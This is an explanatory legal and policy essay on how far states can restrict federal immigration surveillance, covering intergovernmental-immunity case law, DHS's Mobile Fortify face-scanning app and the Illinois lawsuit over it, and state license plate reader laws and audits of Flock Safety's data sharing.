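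Nwauzor v. GEO Group (2025) shows how large such a cost can be. GEO, a private prison company, runs an immigration detention center in Tacoma, Washington, where it paid detainees one dollar a day for work such as cooking and cleaning. The Ninth Circuit held that GEO owed them the state's minimum wage. Washington exempts people held in state and local institutions from that law, and GEO argued that the state was therefore discriminating. The majority compared GEO with other private companies and found that the state treated it no worse. The dissenting judge thought the state's own detention facilities were the right comparison.

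The choice of comparison could decide a case about AI, because police departments sometimes build or run their own systems. If a state law puts duties on private vendors but exempts systems that the state police run in-house, a federal vendor could make GEO's argument.

A 2019 California law went further than a wage rule. It banned private detention facilities, with some exceptions, and ICE relied on private operators for nearly all its detention space in the state. In GEO Group v. Newsom, an enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the law was probably invalid. The law applied to private companies, but its effect was to stop ICE from hiring the contractors it had chosen to run its detention centers. The majority thought that a state could not have this much control over a federal operation, whether the problem was immunity or preemption.

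The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey and Pennsylvania, reached a similar result in CoreCivic v. Governor of New Jersey (2025). New Jersey had barred state, local and private entities from making or renewing contracts for civil immigration detention. The court reasoned that, because the federal government is the only buyer of that service, the state had destroyed the whole market for something that carried out a core federal power. The Justice Department cited this decision, too, in its complaint against Philadelphia.

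The main distinction between the cases is that a minimum wage law changes the price at which a contractor will do the work, while the detention bans left the government with nobody to hire. Both courts said that their rulings on the bans were narrow. Some laws fall between these two kinds. In Boeing v. Movassaghi (2014), the Ninth Circuit struck down a California law on the cleanup of a contaminated site where Boeing was working for the federal government. The law did not forbid the contract, but it prescribed how Boeing had to do the work. A state that ordered a face recognition company to change its matching threshold for federal users would risk the same objection.

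Dissenters in the detention rulings argued that the states had regulated private companies, and that the Supreme Court had stopped treating a burden on a contractor as regulation of the government. Rubenstein agrees with them. Supreme Court precedent generally allows neutral state laws that burden federal work indirectly, even when the burden is heavy, and Congress can override a state law that causes serious trouble. The majorities' best answer is that, in practice, a government that acts only through contractors can lose an operation altogether when a state bans them, and Congress may take years to respond. But "too much control" is hard to measure, and a legislature drafting a rule for AI vendors can't predict how heavy a burden a court will accept.

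Rubenstein also criticizes the Third Circuit for devoting a section of its opinion to New Jersey's intention to obstruct federal detention. In two tax cases, Davis v. Michigan Department of Treasury (1989) and Dawson v. Steager (2019), the Supreme Court examined how each state had defined the favored class and treated the state's reasons as irrelevant. Legislators seldom share a single motive, so a judge who looks for the legislature's motive has wide discretion to find a bad one.

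This criticism seems right to me as a reading of the tax cases, but sponsors of state bills would be unwise to rely on it.

Sponsors of surveillance bills often say they want to hinder ICE, and some lower courts will count that motive against the resulting laws. Snyder took Rubenstein's approach in the California case, accepting that the mask law might be a direct response to federal raids but judging it by its text.

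Federal law can also preempt a neutral state rule for contractors. In Leslie Miller v. Arkansas (1956), the state had convicted a builder of working on an Air Force base without a state contractor's license. Federal procurement law already set the standards for deciding whether a bidder was responsible, and the Supreme Court held that the state could not use its license requirement to review the agency's decision. An AI licensing scheme would have the same weakness if it kept an unlicensed vendor from performing a federal contract. Contractors may also have a defense when the federal government specifically authorized or directed the conduct that a state wants to punish, as long as they stayed within their instructions.

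A local government may try to avoid these limits by acting as a landlord or a customer. King County, Washington, tried this in 2019 at Boeing Field, an airport it owns near Seattle. Private companies there serviced charter flights that ICE used to move and deport detainees, and the county executive ordered that future leases with these companies forbid such work. In United States v. King County (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the order violated the agreement under which the federal government had returned the airport to the county after World War II. It also held that the order violated intergovernmental immunity because it singled out ICE's flights and kept ICE from using the contractors it wanted. The court rejected the county's argument that it was acting as a market participant.

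Rubenstein thinks states have more latitude as buyers and owners than as regulators, and suggests, for example, that they can make bidders disclose all their government contracts. King County shows a possible limit to this latitude. A state can ask what an AI vendor does for its other customers and set standards for the product it buys, but its legal position is weaker if it refuses to deal with a vendor because the vendor also serves ICE. California's order on vendors relies on the state's power as a buyer, so this limit matters for it too.

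### A state's own agencies

States have the most freedom when they limit what their own agencies do for the federal government. Under the anticommandeering rule, Congress cannot order states to carry out federal programs, so a state has a constitutional right to decline to help.

Illinois used this right to pass a law barring local jails from holding immigration detainees for ICE, which had paid some counties to do so. Two of those counties sued, but the Seventh Circuit upheld the law in McHenry County v. Raoul (2022). The law took detention space away from ICE, as the bans in California and New Jersey did, but it applied to the state's own counties, whereas those bans also applied to private companies.

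United States v. California (2019), an earlier Ninth Circuit case with nearly the same name as the badge case, dealt with three state laws. The most important, SB 54, limits what state and local police may do for immigration authorities, including sharing some detainees' release dates. The federal government argued that SB 54 obstructed its work. The court accepted that the law might make that work harder, but held that California could refuse to help. A federal statute forbids states to restrict the sharing of information about a person's immigration status, but the court read it narrowly and held that it did not cover release dates. On that reading, the statute probably would not cover records of where a car has been either.

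The other two laws in the 2019 case regulated more than the state's own staff. The court allowed California to require employers to tell workers about coming immigration inspections, because that rule bound employers, not federal agents. It also allowed most of a law on state inspections of detention centers, but not an extra review that applied only to immigration detainees. California argued that the added burden was trivial, but the court refused to make an exception for small burdens. The panel in the badge case later relied on that refusal.

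The most recent decision concerns surveillance technology more directly. Virginia set conditions for 287(g) agreements, under which local officers enforce federal immigration law. One condition, according to All Virginia News, is that ICE not use surveillance technology. Agreements that did not comply by September 1, 2026, were to be void. On November 23, the Fourth Circuit let Virginia enforce these conditions, in the same decision that kept the mask law blocked. Heytens wrote that the law setting the conditions neither regulates the federal government directly nor stops private parties from contracting with it. The existing agreements already allowed the local side to leave, so the state could make that choice for its own agencies.

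A state can't regulate a federal face recognition app, but it can therefore limit local officers' use of it by telling its sheriffs and police not to sign agreements that involve the app, or to end existing ones. ICE's own officers may go on scanning faces in Virginia without any agreement. The ruling is also preliminary, and the federal government could still ask for further review.

The Justice Department has not conceded that refusals to cooperate are lawful. On August 24 it expanded its Philadelphia case to challenge parts of another city ordinance, according to ILRC, a legal center that supports immigrants. One of those provisions bars city employees from holding people who are otherwise free to go merely because immigration authorities have asked them to. The precedents from Illinois and California favor the city here, much more than they did on masks.

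### Four rules on face recognition

The following example applies the test and the cases above to four rules a state might consider. A court could see some details differently.

Suppose first that the state bans federal agents from using face recognition within its borders. This is direct regulation, and it would almost certainly fail, even if the state also banned its own police from using it or added exceptions for emergencies. The legislature might instead forbid anyone to scan a stranger's face without consent. That law would also cover an ordinary citizen with a phone, so it looks more like a speed limit than the badge rule did. But Johnson also says that even the law against murder cannot control a US marshal who is carrying out federal law. An agent who scanned a face under orders would have a strong claim to immunity, unless the scan went beyond what federal law authorized.

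Suppose the state next forbids companies to sell face recognition to immigration authorities. The rule binds only private vendors, but it treats one federal customer worse than every other customer. It would probably fail as discrimination, and the vendor could make a second argument based on CoreCivic. Extending the ban to all government customers would remove the most obvious discrimination if the state's own police were included. A court might still find, as in GEO Group v. Newsom, that the state was overriding the federal government's choice of contractors. A ban on all sales would be more neutral, and the federal government would not be the only buyer in that market. But it would also end uses the state may want to keep, such as unlocking a phone.

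A third rule requires every company that sells face recognition in the state to publish its error rates and keep logs of searches. This rule has a good chance of surviving if it covers all sellers equally. It resembles the minimum wage in Nwauzor more than the detention bans, since the government can still buy the product. North Dakota v. United States (1990) also provides some support, because the Supreme Court let the state impose labeling and reporting rules on companies that shipped liquor to military bases.

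The rule's logging requirement, however, is more vulnerable to legal challenge than its testing requirement. A company can test its software once and publish the error rates without involving any federal customer, but logs record what a particular customer did. With ICE's app Mobile Fortify, CBP runs the matching models, and the vendor, NEC, may never see the searches. A state could not order the agency to keep a log. If a vendor does hold the records, a federal contract might forbid their disclosure, and the state's demand to see them could then be preempted. The state would do better to require vendors to include logging in the product and require its own agencies to turn it on.

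The fourth rule requires all data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, to get a person's consent before selling their location or biometric data. Rubenstein considers data brokers the clearest example of what states can regulate. The duty falls on a company that may have no federal contract, and it is the same whether the buyer is ICE or an advertiser. Vermont, California, Oregon and Texas already require brokers to register, and California also lets residents ask all registered brokers at once to delete their information. A legislature could undermine the rule by letting its own police buy data without consent while barring federal agencies from doing so, which would repeat the mistake in California's mask law. Brokers might also challenge the rule under the First Amendment, since in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont limit on the sale of pharmacy records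 as a restriction on speech.

A consent rule would reduce the data federal agencies can buy, including license plate records from private companies if the law defines location data broadly enough. It would not affect passport and visa photos, which the federal government collects itself and which Mobile Fortify can search.

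## Homeland Security's face-scanning apps in federal and local hands

In January 2026 Illinois and Chicago asked a federal court to hold the Department of Homeland Security to limits set by Congress in its use of Mobile Fortify, a face-scanning app. By then the department had also planned a similar app for local police, many of whom, unlike federal agents, take orders from states and cities.

### What Mobile Fortify does

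The app can scan faces and fingerprints, and it searches several government databases for a match. Illinois and Chicago name three of these in their complaint, *Illinois v Trump Administration* (2026). They are the Traveler Verification Service, which CBP uses to check travelers at ports of entry; a Border Patrol system for seizures and apprehensions; and the department's Automated Biometric Identification System, which holds immigration histories. The databases contain more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), though one person can appear in many images. When the app finds a match, it shows the agent biographical details and any removal order, according to Cox.

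The department keeps the photos and fingerprints for 15 years, including those of US citizens. At ports of entry, by contrast, citizens could decline to be photographed, and CBP kept the photos of those who agreed only until it had verified their identities.

An internal Privacy Threshold Analysis from February 2025 sets out when agents may use the app. The department uses these documents to decide whether a tool needs a fuller privacy review. This one permits a scan whenever agents "encounter an individual or associates of that individual", and it allows them to collect information regardless of citizenship, on the grounds that agents don't know whether someone is a citizen when they first meet. ICE also holds that people cannot refuse a scan, according to a document Cox obtained earlier.

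Illinois and Chicago alleged that agents used the app more than 100,000 times in the seven months after its launch around June 2025. By June 2026 the total had passed 200,000, according to people who heard ICE official Matthew Elliston speak at a border security conference and relayed his remarks to 404 Media. Neither figure shows how many different people agents scanned, or how many of them were citizens.

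Less information is available about errors. Cox writes that the app has made mistakes. Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project told Anderson that ICE had detained people whom face recognition had wrongly identified. Neither gives a count of errors, which would mean little without the number of scans that produced a match. The app can also fail to find a match, as it did with Luis Martinez near Minneapolis.

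The complaint describes three encounters in Illinois. In Chicago, agents stopped Jesus Gutierrez, a citizen walking home from the gym without identification. They handcuffed him and put him in their car before they scanned his face and accepted that he was a citizen. In Aurora, Border Patrol agents stopped two teenagers on bicycles near a high school. One said he was 16 and a citizen, and an agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?" In the third case, an agent photographed a man on his way to work and asked him to take off his hat. ABC7 Chicago's *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* reported that state lawmakers objected in particular to scans of children.

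### What Illinois and Chicago asked for

Illinois and Chicago sued on January 12, 2026, four months after the department began Operation Midway Blitz, a large immigration enforcement campaign in the Chicago area. They challenged seven policies, including warrantless arrests, the use of tear gas and what they called the Biometric Scanning Policy. They asked the court to declare the policies unlawful, cancel them and forbid agents to carry them out. The state also asked it to monitor compliance, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Files Lawsuit Against Trump Administration* (2026).

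They argue mainly that Congress never authorized the scans. By their reading, federal statutes let the department collect biometrics from visa applicants and from people entering or leaving the country. Away from the border, it may collect them only from noncitizens against whom it has started removal proceedings. A teenager on a bicycle in Aurora fits none of these descriptions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, a court can set aside an action that exceeds the agency's authority. The department could reply that being allowed to collect biometrics in some situations does not bar it from collecting them in others.

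The same act requires an agency to give reasons when it changes its policy. The plaintiffs say that CBP used to scan people only at ports of entry, and citizens only with their consent, while ICE scanned people who were already in removal proceedings. They argue that neither agency explained the change. Winning on this point alone might not end the scans, because the department could adopt the same policy again with a better explanation.

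Both arguments require the plaintiffs to show a "final agency action", a settled decision with legal consequences rather than a series of choices by individual agents. The privacy analysis helps the plaintiffs because it puts the permission to scan in writing.

The suit also claims more broadly that the department acted *ultra vires*, or beyond any power Congress gave it, and that it violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. The plaintiffs argued that the campaign displaced state policy and punished Illinois for refusing to help with immigration enforcement.

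### Why the state's biometric law was no help

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private entities to publish a policy on the biometric data they hold and to get written consent before collecting it. The complaint mentions the act but makes no claim under it. In the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the definition of a private entity covers individuals, companies and other groups, and excludes state and local agencies and the state's courts. It doesn't mention federal agencies, but these are not private in any ordinary sense, and the complaint describes the act as a law about private companies. Even if a court stretched the definition to include ICE, the constitutional ban on states directly regulating the federal government would defeat a claim under the act.

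A suit against the app's vendor, NEC, would raise different problems. Section 25 of the act, *740 ILCS 14/25*, exempts contractors of state agencies and local governments while they are doing work for those bodies. HRD's *Illinois court limits BIPA exemption for government contractors using fingerprint clocks* reports that an Illinois court limited that exemption in the case of a company that claimed it because it had a government contract. Federal contractors get no such exemption, so on its face the act could apply to NEC. But NEC could argue that Illinois treats federal contractors worse than its own, the same defect as in Washington State's Hanford law. Illinois would also have to show that NEC itself collects or holds the face data, but CBP runs the matching.

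The suit's claims are federal, although Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* describes it as grounded in state privacy law. The lawyers used state law to show how the scans harmed Illinois, because a plaintiff in federal court must show an injury of its own. The complaint discusses the Illinois Constitution, which expressly protects against invasions of privacy. The plaintiffs say that without a warrant, the government can compel someone to give biometric information only through a grand jury subpoena backed by individualized suspicion.

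### The rulings so far

On November 30, 2026, Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the suit because the state and city lacked standing. A plaintiff seeking an order about future conduct must show that the conduct is likely to harm it, and they had not done so. Ellis did not decide whether the scans were lawful. According to a Chicago Sun-Times report quoted in *Isabel's afternoon roundup* (Miller, 2026), she found that many agents had left Illinois before the complaint was filed, leaving only "speculation as to possible future alleged misconduct".

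The Chicago Focal's *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026) reported that the surge of agents officials had feared for 2026 also never reached the level of the earlier campaign. Ellis relied in part on the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Illinois, which had thrown out an order she issued in a related case in November 2025 to limit agents' use of force.

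Her earlier rulings were procedural, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*. In February she let Illinois and Chicago use evidence the government had produced in the related case brought by protesters and journalists. In June she signed a confidentiality order. In October, at the government's request, she quashed a subpoena the state and city had sent to the Coalition for Humane Immigrant Rights, though she left them free to try again. Her other orders dealt with deadlines, lawyers' appearances, the length of briefs and which outside groups could file them.

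The dismissal is without prejudice, so Illinois and Chicago may file an amended complaint by February 1, 2027. Ellis advised them to limit it to policies in which they have "a direct interest" and which agents are actively enforcing when they file. The face-scanning claim may be easier to revive than some of the others, because agents can use an app without arriving in large numbers and the department will hold the photos it took in 2025 until 2040. A direct interest is harder to show. The person photographed has an obvious one, but a state has to explain how a scan of a resident injures the state itself.

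People whom agents have scanned or recorded are bringing their own cases. In Maine, observers of immigration operations allege that agents used phones to identify them by their faces and license plates, according to Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS use of facial recognition against protesters*. In another federal suit, filed in July 2026, the plaintiffs bring a First Amendment challenge to what they call a secret "Protester Surveillance Policy" (*Complaint*, 2026). Such suits could limit the app for everyone, but a state or city doesn't control when individuals sue or what they settle for.

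### The department's own rules

For now, the main limits on street scans are the department's own rules, and it has removed the most detailed of them, Directive 026-11 on face recognition. The directive, issued in September 2023, required the department to test every use for unintended bias and barred officers from treating a match as the sole basis for any law enforcement or civil enforcement action. It also required three oversight offices to review new and existing uses. Citizens could generally opt out only of uses unrelated to law enforcement.

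The complaint says the department rescinded the directive on or before February 14, 2025, about four months before Mobile Fortify's launch. The directive has also disappeared from the department's website, according to Biometric Update. It is still uncertain which rules are in force, and Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* cites a warning about this from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. Agents and the public cannot know what a policy allows if the department cannot say whether it applies.

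The directive probably wouldn't have let Gutierrez refuse a scan, because its opt-out did not cover law enforcement. The rule against relying on a match alone would have mattered more, because it required agents to look for other evidence before an arrest. But a resident could not necessarily have enforced that rule in court, and the department could drop it without asking Congress or any state. CBP's limits on keeping travelers' photos were somewhat harder to drop because the department had adopted them through formal rulemaking.

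The department maintains that its methods are constitutional. It told NPR that ICE uses technology to investigate crime and support law enforcement "while respecting civil liberties and privacy interests". A scan can help the person scanned. Gutierrez had no identification, and agents might have held him longer if the app had not confirmed what he told them. But because the app is fast, agents can also easily scan people they have no particular reason to suspect, and a citizen's photo is still kept for 15 years even if the scan clears them in seconds.

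The app's stated purpose has also been a weak limit on its use. According to the privacy analysis, the app is meant to identify noncitizens subject to removal, but Bloomberg reported that agents had pulled images while detaining American protesters. In June 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin acknowledged at a congressional hearing that the department had used face recognition on protesters. It had identified people at demonstrations in Oregon who later appeared outside a detention center in Newark, New Jersey. The administration denies that it keeps a database of protesters.

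### The version for local police

That same month, Cox published a privacy analysis he had obtained from CBP through a records request. It covers a second app, the ICE Task Force Module, which appears to be Mobile Identify under a new name. The department designed the app for state and local officers in the 287(g) program, particularly those working under the Task Force Model, which lets them make immigration arrests during their ordinary duties. Anderson says about 1,300 agencies participate in that model. Cox, using ICE's website, counted 1,220 agencies in the whole program, in 32 states and two territories.

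A local officer would see much less than a federal agent does. The officer photographs someone's face, and the app compares the photo with more than 250 million records from Homeland Security and the State Department. The screen shows either an instruction to "not detain or arrest under ICE jurisdiction" or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. The instruction concerns only immigration, so the officer could presumably still hold the person for a state offense. The published description lists only these two results, and it is unclear what appears when the search finds no match.

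This design keeps most personal details off the officer's phone and lets ICE decide what to pass on. It also leaves the local agency with little to inspect, because Homeland Security keeps the photo in an internal system for 15 years. A police chief or city auditor who wanted to review the scans would need Homeland Security's help, unless officers kept their own notes.

It isn't clear whether any local officer has used the app. The analysis lists a launch date of September 24, 2025, and NPR inferred from this that police were probably already using it. But Mobile Identify became public only that November, and it disappeared from Google's app store soon afterward. Cox wrote that it was unclear when, or even if, the department would release the app to local police. The department did not answer his questions and declined to tell NPR how the app is used. Neither report identifies a police agency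 that has it. A launch date on an internal form may be only a plan, so the headline on Anderson's article, that some local police have access, is stronger than the evidence supports.

It is also unknown whether an officer would need a reason to stop someone before scanning. Garvie asked whether police could simply walk around photographing people to look for immigrants. Nate Wessler of the ACLU objected that the app would draw police into immigration decisions they aren't trained to make. The department told NPR it wants its local partners to have the tools they need to support its deportation mission. Six Democratic members of Congress have proposed a bill that would restrict Mobile Fortify and abolish the local version.

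### Whose rules a local officer follows

An officer who uses the Task Force Module answers to both the federal government and a state. The federal statute behind 287(g) lets state and local officers do immigration work under federal supervision only "to the extent consistent with State and local law". A state that forbids its police to use face recognition therefore has a good argument that the ban still applies. The federal government could answer that the officer is doing federal work with a federal tool, and that the state is regulating a federal operation. That answer is weaker because 287(g) agreements are voluntary under federal law, and states may generally keep their own agencies out of immigration enforcement, as Illinois did with its county jails (McHenry County v. Raoul).

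A more recent ruling in Illinois also favors the states. In 2025, a district judge dismissed the federal government's lawsuit over limits that the state, Chicago and other local bodies place on cooperation with immigration authorities. According to *United States v. State of Illinois* (Jhaveri, Price and Arun, 2025), the judge rejected the argument that these policies regulate the federal government directly. She also doubted that they could discriminate against it, since no other government enforces civil immigration law and so there was none to compare it with. The federal government's appeal was pending in January 2026.

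The safest design for a state is to put a condition on the agreement itself, as Virginia does, because the state then doesn't have to argue about whom an officer was serving during a particular stop. A state or city's direct ban should cover all its officers, on any device, including when they work under federal supervision. The bans in Minneapolis and San Francisco don't clearly do this.

A government that doesn't want a complete ban could still require its officers to report the time, place and reason for the stop whenever they scan someone. These reports would create a local record of the searches, even though only Homeland Security holds the results.

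A city can do less than a state because it cannot command state police. The Texas Highway Patrol has joined the 287(g) program. If its troopers receive the app, they could use it in any Texas city, whatever the city council has decided about face recognition.

Some states go further and require local agencies to cooperate. Texas's Senate Bill 8 (2025) makes sheriffs who run jails seek 287(g) agreements, and Louisiana has Act 399, the felony law that complicated the New Orleans debate. State laws like these will usually override a conflicting city ordinance, but they don't necessarily require officers to scan faces. ICE also offers agreements that cover only people already in jail, and a sheriff with one of those may not need a street app. An officer could also check someone's status by calling ICE.

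A Louisiana police chief who refused a formal ICE request to use the app would personally risk prosecution, because a prosecutor could treat the refusal as a crime even if the law doesn't mention face recognition. The constitutional rule that protects states from federal commands would do little to help the chief, since the command to cooperate would come from Louisiana.

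## State license plate laws and the controls built into Flock's network

States can do more about license plate searches than about face scans because their own police control many of the cameras. But the vendor that stores the plate records can give thousands of other agencies access to them. The largest vendor is Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a study of police records by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, reports that Flock claimed more than 80,000 cameras in 49 states by October 2025. California, Illinois, Virginia and Washington have passed laws on who may use such records, and Flock has added controls that it says help its customers comply.

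### How one agency searches another's cameras

Each police department that buys Flock's product has its own network of cameras, whose records go into Flock's central database. Officers can search it by a car's color, make or roof rack as well as by plate number. How far a search reaches depends on what other agencies share, and there are several ways to share:

- One-to-one sharing opens a department's records to another agency that it has picked by name. Agencies can send each other requests, and the owner of the cameras accepts or declines.
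- A department can also share with every agency within a given distance, such as 10 miles.
- Statewide lookup opens the records to Flock's police customers in the same state.
- National Lookup does the same for the whole country. An administrator turns it on by ticking one box. Flock told Senator Ron Wyden that 75 percent of its police customers had opted in, according to The Bulwark's *The Next Frontier of the Deportation Wars*.
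- Watch lists, which police call hotlists, produce alerts without a search, and an agency can subscribe to lists that others compile. Flock's customers can share lists of their own, and ACLU of Maine quotes a company announcement that every subscriber to such a list gets an alert at the next sighting.

Flock Safety says in *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) that the customer makes all decisions about sharing. But two police departments have said a lookup setting was on without their approval.

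An officer must type a reason for each search. Flock then records the search in one audit log for the officer's own agency and another for each agency whose cameras the search covered. These logs don't show what the search found.

### Four state laws

The four laws bind the people who hold the records. None of them orders federal agents or out-of-state officers not to search, and a state generally can't give them that order.

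| Law | Whom it binds | Main limit on sharing | What keeps outsiders out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 34 (2015) | State and local agencies | Only with other California agencies | Each agency's own choices |
| Illinois (2023) | Anyone who owns or operates a reader | Not for enforcing certain immigration and health care laws | A written promise from out-of-state police |
| Virginia (2025) | Virginia police, and vendors that want to sell to them | Not with federal or other states' databases | State approval of the vendor's system |
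| Washington, SB 6002 (2026) | State and local agencies, and vendors | Direct access only for authorized Washington agencies | Controls that the vendor must build |

California has the simplest rule. California Civil Code section 1798.90.55 lets a public agency share plate data only with another public agency, a term that covers the state, its cities and counties, and their subdivisions. The state attorney general explained in a 2023 bulletin that this excludes federal and out-of-state agencies. A California department therefore can't open its records to the FBI, even for a murder case. But it may open them to any other police force in California, including one whose officers do favors for federal agents. The section doesn't count data hosting as sharing, so departments can keep their records with a company like Flock.

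Illinois restricts data sharing by the purpose of the search. Illinois General Assembly's *User of automated license plate readers; prohibitions* bars anyone who runs a reader from sharing its data to help enforce a law that interferes with lawful health care, including abortion, or that permits detaining or investigating people over their immigration status. Out-of-state police must first declare in writing that they won't use the data for these purposes, but the section sets no penalty for a false declaration. The ban covers sharing with "any state or local jurisdiction", and the section's definition of a law enforcement agency doesn't mention federal ones, which is an odd gap because immigration enforcement is mainly federal work.

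The Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies* lets police search plate data only to investigate a suspected violation of Virginia or local law, a missing or endangered person, or human trafficking. A federal immigration offense alone doesn't qualify. The state's purchasing division may not approve a system unless the vendor certifies that it will share data only at the police customer's request and for a purpose the law allows, and that the system can delete plate data after 21 days. The contract must also require the vendor to tell the police about any subpoena or other outside request, unless the law forbids disclosure. An officer who deliberately searches for another purpose commits a misdemeanor, and the state can't use the resulting evidence.

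Virginia exempts the audit logs from its public records law. Its police must check their own logs at least every 30 days and publish yearly reports that include any unauthorized searches they found. But outside researchers can't demand the logs to look for unauthorized searches the police missed.

Washington had no law on plate readers when the University of Washington study came out. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) took effect on March 30, 2026, and goes furthest in regulating vendors directly. Vendors must provide technical controls that prevent access by unauthorized agencies, "including federal civil immigration enforcement", and ship the product with unauthorized sharing turned off. They may not change the software without the agency's knowledge or consent. A violation by a company with a government contract counts as an unfair business practice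 under the state's consumer protection act, and an injured person can sue for damages.

Washington's law shuts out other states' police as well as immigration enforcement, and it makes the Washington agencies the legal owners of the data their systems collect. Both provisions make it harder to argue that the immigration clause is the kind of discrimination against the federal government that courts have struck down elsewhere. A state may generally refuse to give federal agents its own records, as the Ninth Circuit held when it upheld California's SB 54. A vendor that stores those records is working for the state's agencies. Washington would have a weaker case if it used the law to stop a vendor from sharing records that came from private cameras. Flock has private customers, and Yakima's police had access to cameras at 92 Lowe's hardware stores.

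It is too early to tell how well the Washington law works. Agencies had until late September to register their systems, and the attorney general's model policies aren't due until July 2027. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) System Registration* form requires the head of each agency to certify that its system meets the law. A police chief who signs it is certifying software that the vendor controls.

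### The Illinois audit and the federal pilots

In June 2025 Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias announced an audit of Flock's data sharing at a sample of 12 local police agencies. Two months later his office reported that CBP had gained access to Illinois cameras, and he ordered Flock to end that access, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*. His office said that Flock lacked proper safeguards and had been running a pilot program with CBP without its leaders' knowledge, according to *State says Flock Safety broke the law* (2025).

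Giannoulias called the access a clear violation of state law, but a violation is harder to establish than the access itself. An Associated Press report in Capitol Fax's *Giannoulias audit shows Illinois license plate data shared with US Customs* (2025) noted that he hadn't said CBP was looking for immigration information, and Illinois Times reported the counterargument that the agency may have been investigating human trafficking. Both points matter because the 2023 law depends on purpose and doesn't name federal agencies. WAND, a television station, described the access as a violation of a different state law, the Trust Act. A sample of 12 agencies can't show how common the access was across Illinois.

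Flock had earlier denied having federal contracts, but on August 25, 2025, its chief executive acknowledged "limited pilots" with CBP and with Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), another branch of the department. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Langley (2025) wrote that the pilots were meant to combat human trafficking and fentanyl, that Flock had paused them the week before, and that some of its public statements had been inaccurate. He also conceded that the company had not created separate permissions for federal users. Local administrators therefore had no special category to help them distinguish federal agencies from others when deciding whom to give access. CBP had access to about 80,000 cameras, according to 404 Media reporting cited in Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025).

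Within weeks, Giannoulias's office found the same problem outside Flock's network. Police in the Chicago suburb of Forest Park had shared plate data with CBP, and the office told another vendor, Motorola Solutions, to help the department shut off the sharing (Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*).

### What the Washington records showed

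The University of Washington researchers had no official power to audit, so in July 2025 they used public records laws to request audit logs and sharing settings from 48 Washington agencies that used Flock. By the time of the report, 35 jurisdictions had sent records. The researchers then compared whom each agency had agreed to share with and who had searched its cameras.

At least eight agencies had opened one-to-one sharing with the US Border Patrol, part of CBP, at some point in 2025. They were the Benton County sheriff and the police of Arlington, Auburn, Lakewood, Richland, Sunnyside, Wenatchee and Yakima. At least ten other police departments had not explicitly authorized the Border Patrol, but their logs contained its searches. Dozens of Border Patrol users ran thousands of searches between May and August. Some gave reasons such as "immigration", and others only "investigation" or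 "targeting".

The Border Patrol's access to the ten departments' networks is harder to explain. Flock may have granted it, or the departments may have ticked the National Lookup box without realizing that this also gave federal users access. The records didn't show whether the box was ticked. Renton's settings listed 91 networks that shared with its police, but the department's searches reached as many as 6,511 networks, so an administrator who read the list would have had little idea how far the system extended.

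Police leaders could be unaware of the Border Patrol's searches even when their department had deliberately turned on sharing. Officials in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood said they learned of the searches from the researchers, according to Government Technology's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies*. Auburn and Lakewood were among the eight departments with one-to-one sharing, which someone at each department had presumably approved.

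The study also found proxy searches, which police run on another agency's behalf. On May 23, 2025, a user at the Yakima County sheriff's office ran two searches with "ICE" as the reason, covering 89 networks and appearing in the logs of at least ten other Washington agencies. Police in other states ran many more such searches of Washington cameras. The state's Keep Washington Working law restricts help with civil immigration enforcement, and the researchers concluded that the Yakima searches almost certainly broke it. The case against the Border Patrol's searches as a whole is less clear, because some of the stated reasons, such as "narcotics trafficking", suggest criminal investigations.

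Only the Olympia police, the Mount Vernon police and the Kittitas County sheriff had logs with neither Border Patrol searches nor proxy searches for immigration authorities. The researchers linked this to a policy of sharing only within Washington, though their table lists out-of-state organizations in Kittitas County's settings. The explanation is plausible for the two police departments, and it is a reason to prefer a simple geographic limit to a rule about purposes.

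Flock Safety's *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) objected that the researchers hadn't contacted the company and that their report contained many errors. Flock said it never enrolls agencies in automatic sharing and had already removed federal agencies from both lookups. The claim about federal agencies doesn't contradict the study, because the study's logs end in August 2025, around the time Flock announced the change, and can't show whether it worked.

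### Mountain View's settings

The police department in Mountain View, California, tried to prevent this kind of access before its first camera went live. It worked with Flock on a design that barred out-of-state sharing and required the police chief or a designee to approve each agency's access. These rules were stricter than state law, which would have let any California agency search.

The design failed in two ways. From August to November 2024, nationwide search was on for what was then Mountain View's only camera, and several federal agencies searched its data, including offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) says Flock turned on the setting without the police department's permission or knowledge. Statewide search was also on for 29 of the city's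 30 cameras, and police didn't turn it off until January 5, 2026, about 17 months after the program began.

Only one camera was exposed to federal searches, for about three months, but Flock had not kept records from that period, so nobody can tell whether the searches returned any plates. The city said it found the problem through its own audit, while Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police turn off license plate cameras after data sharing breach* (2026) credits the discovery to a records request from the local newspaper. The police chief, who had found the cameras useful, turned them all off and said he no longer had confidence in the vendor.

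Soon after Lynnwood, Washington, turned on its cameras in June 2025, police there discovered that a "vendor-enabled" nationwide search gave wider access than they had authorized, Techdirt reported. They had Flock disable it.

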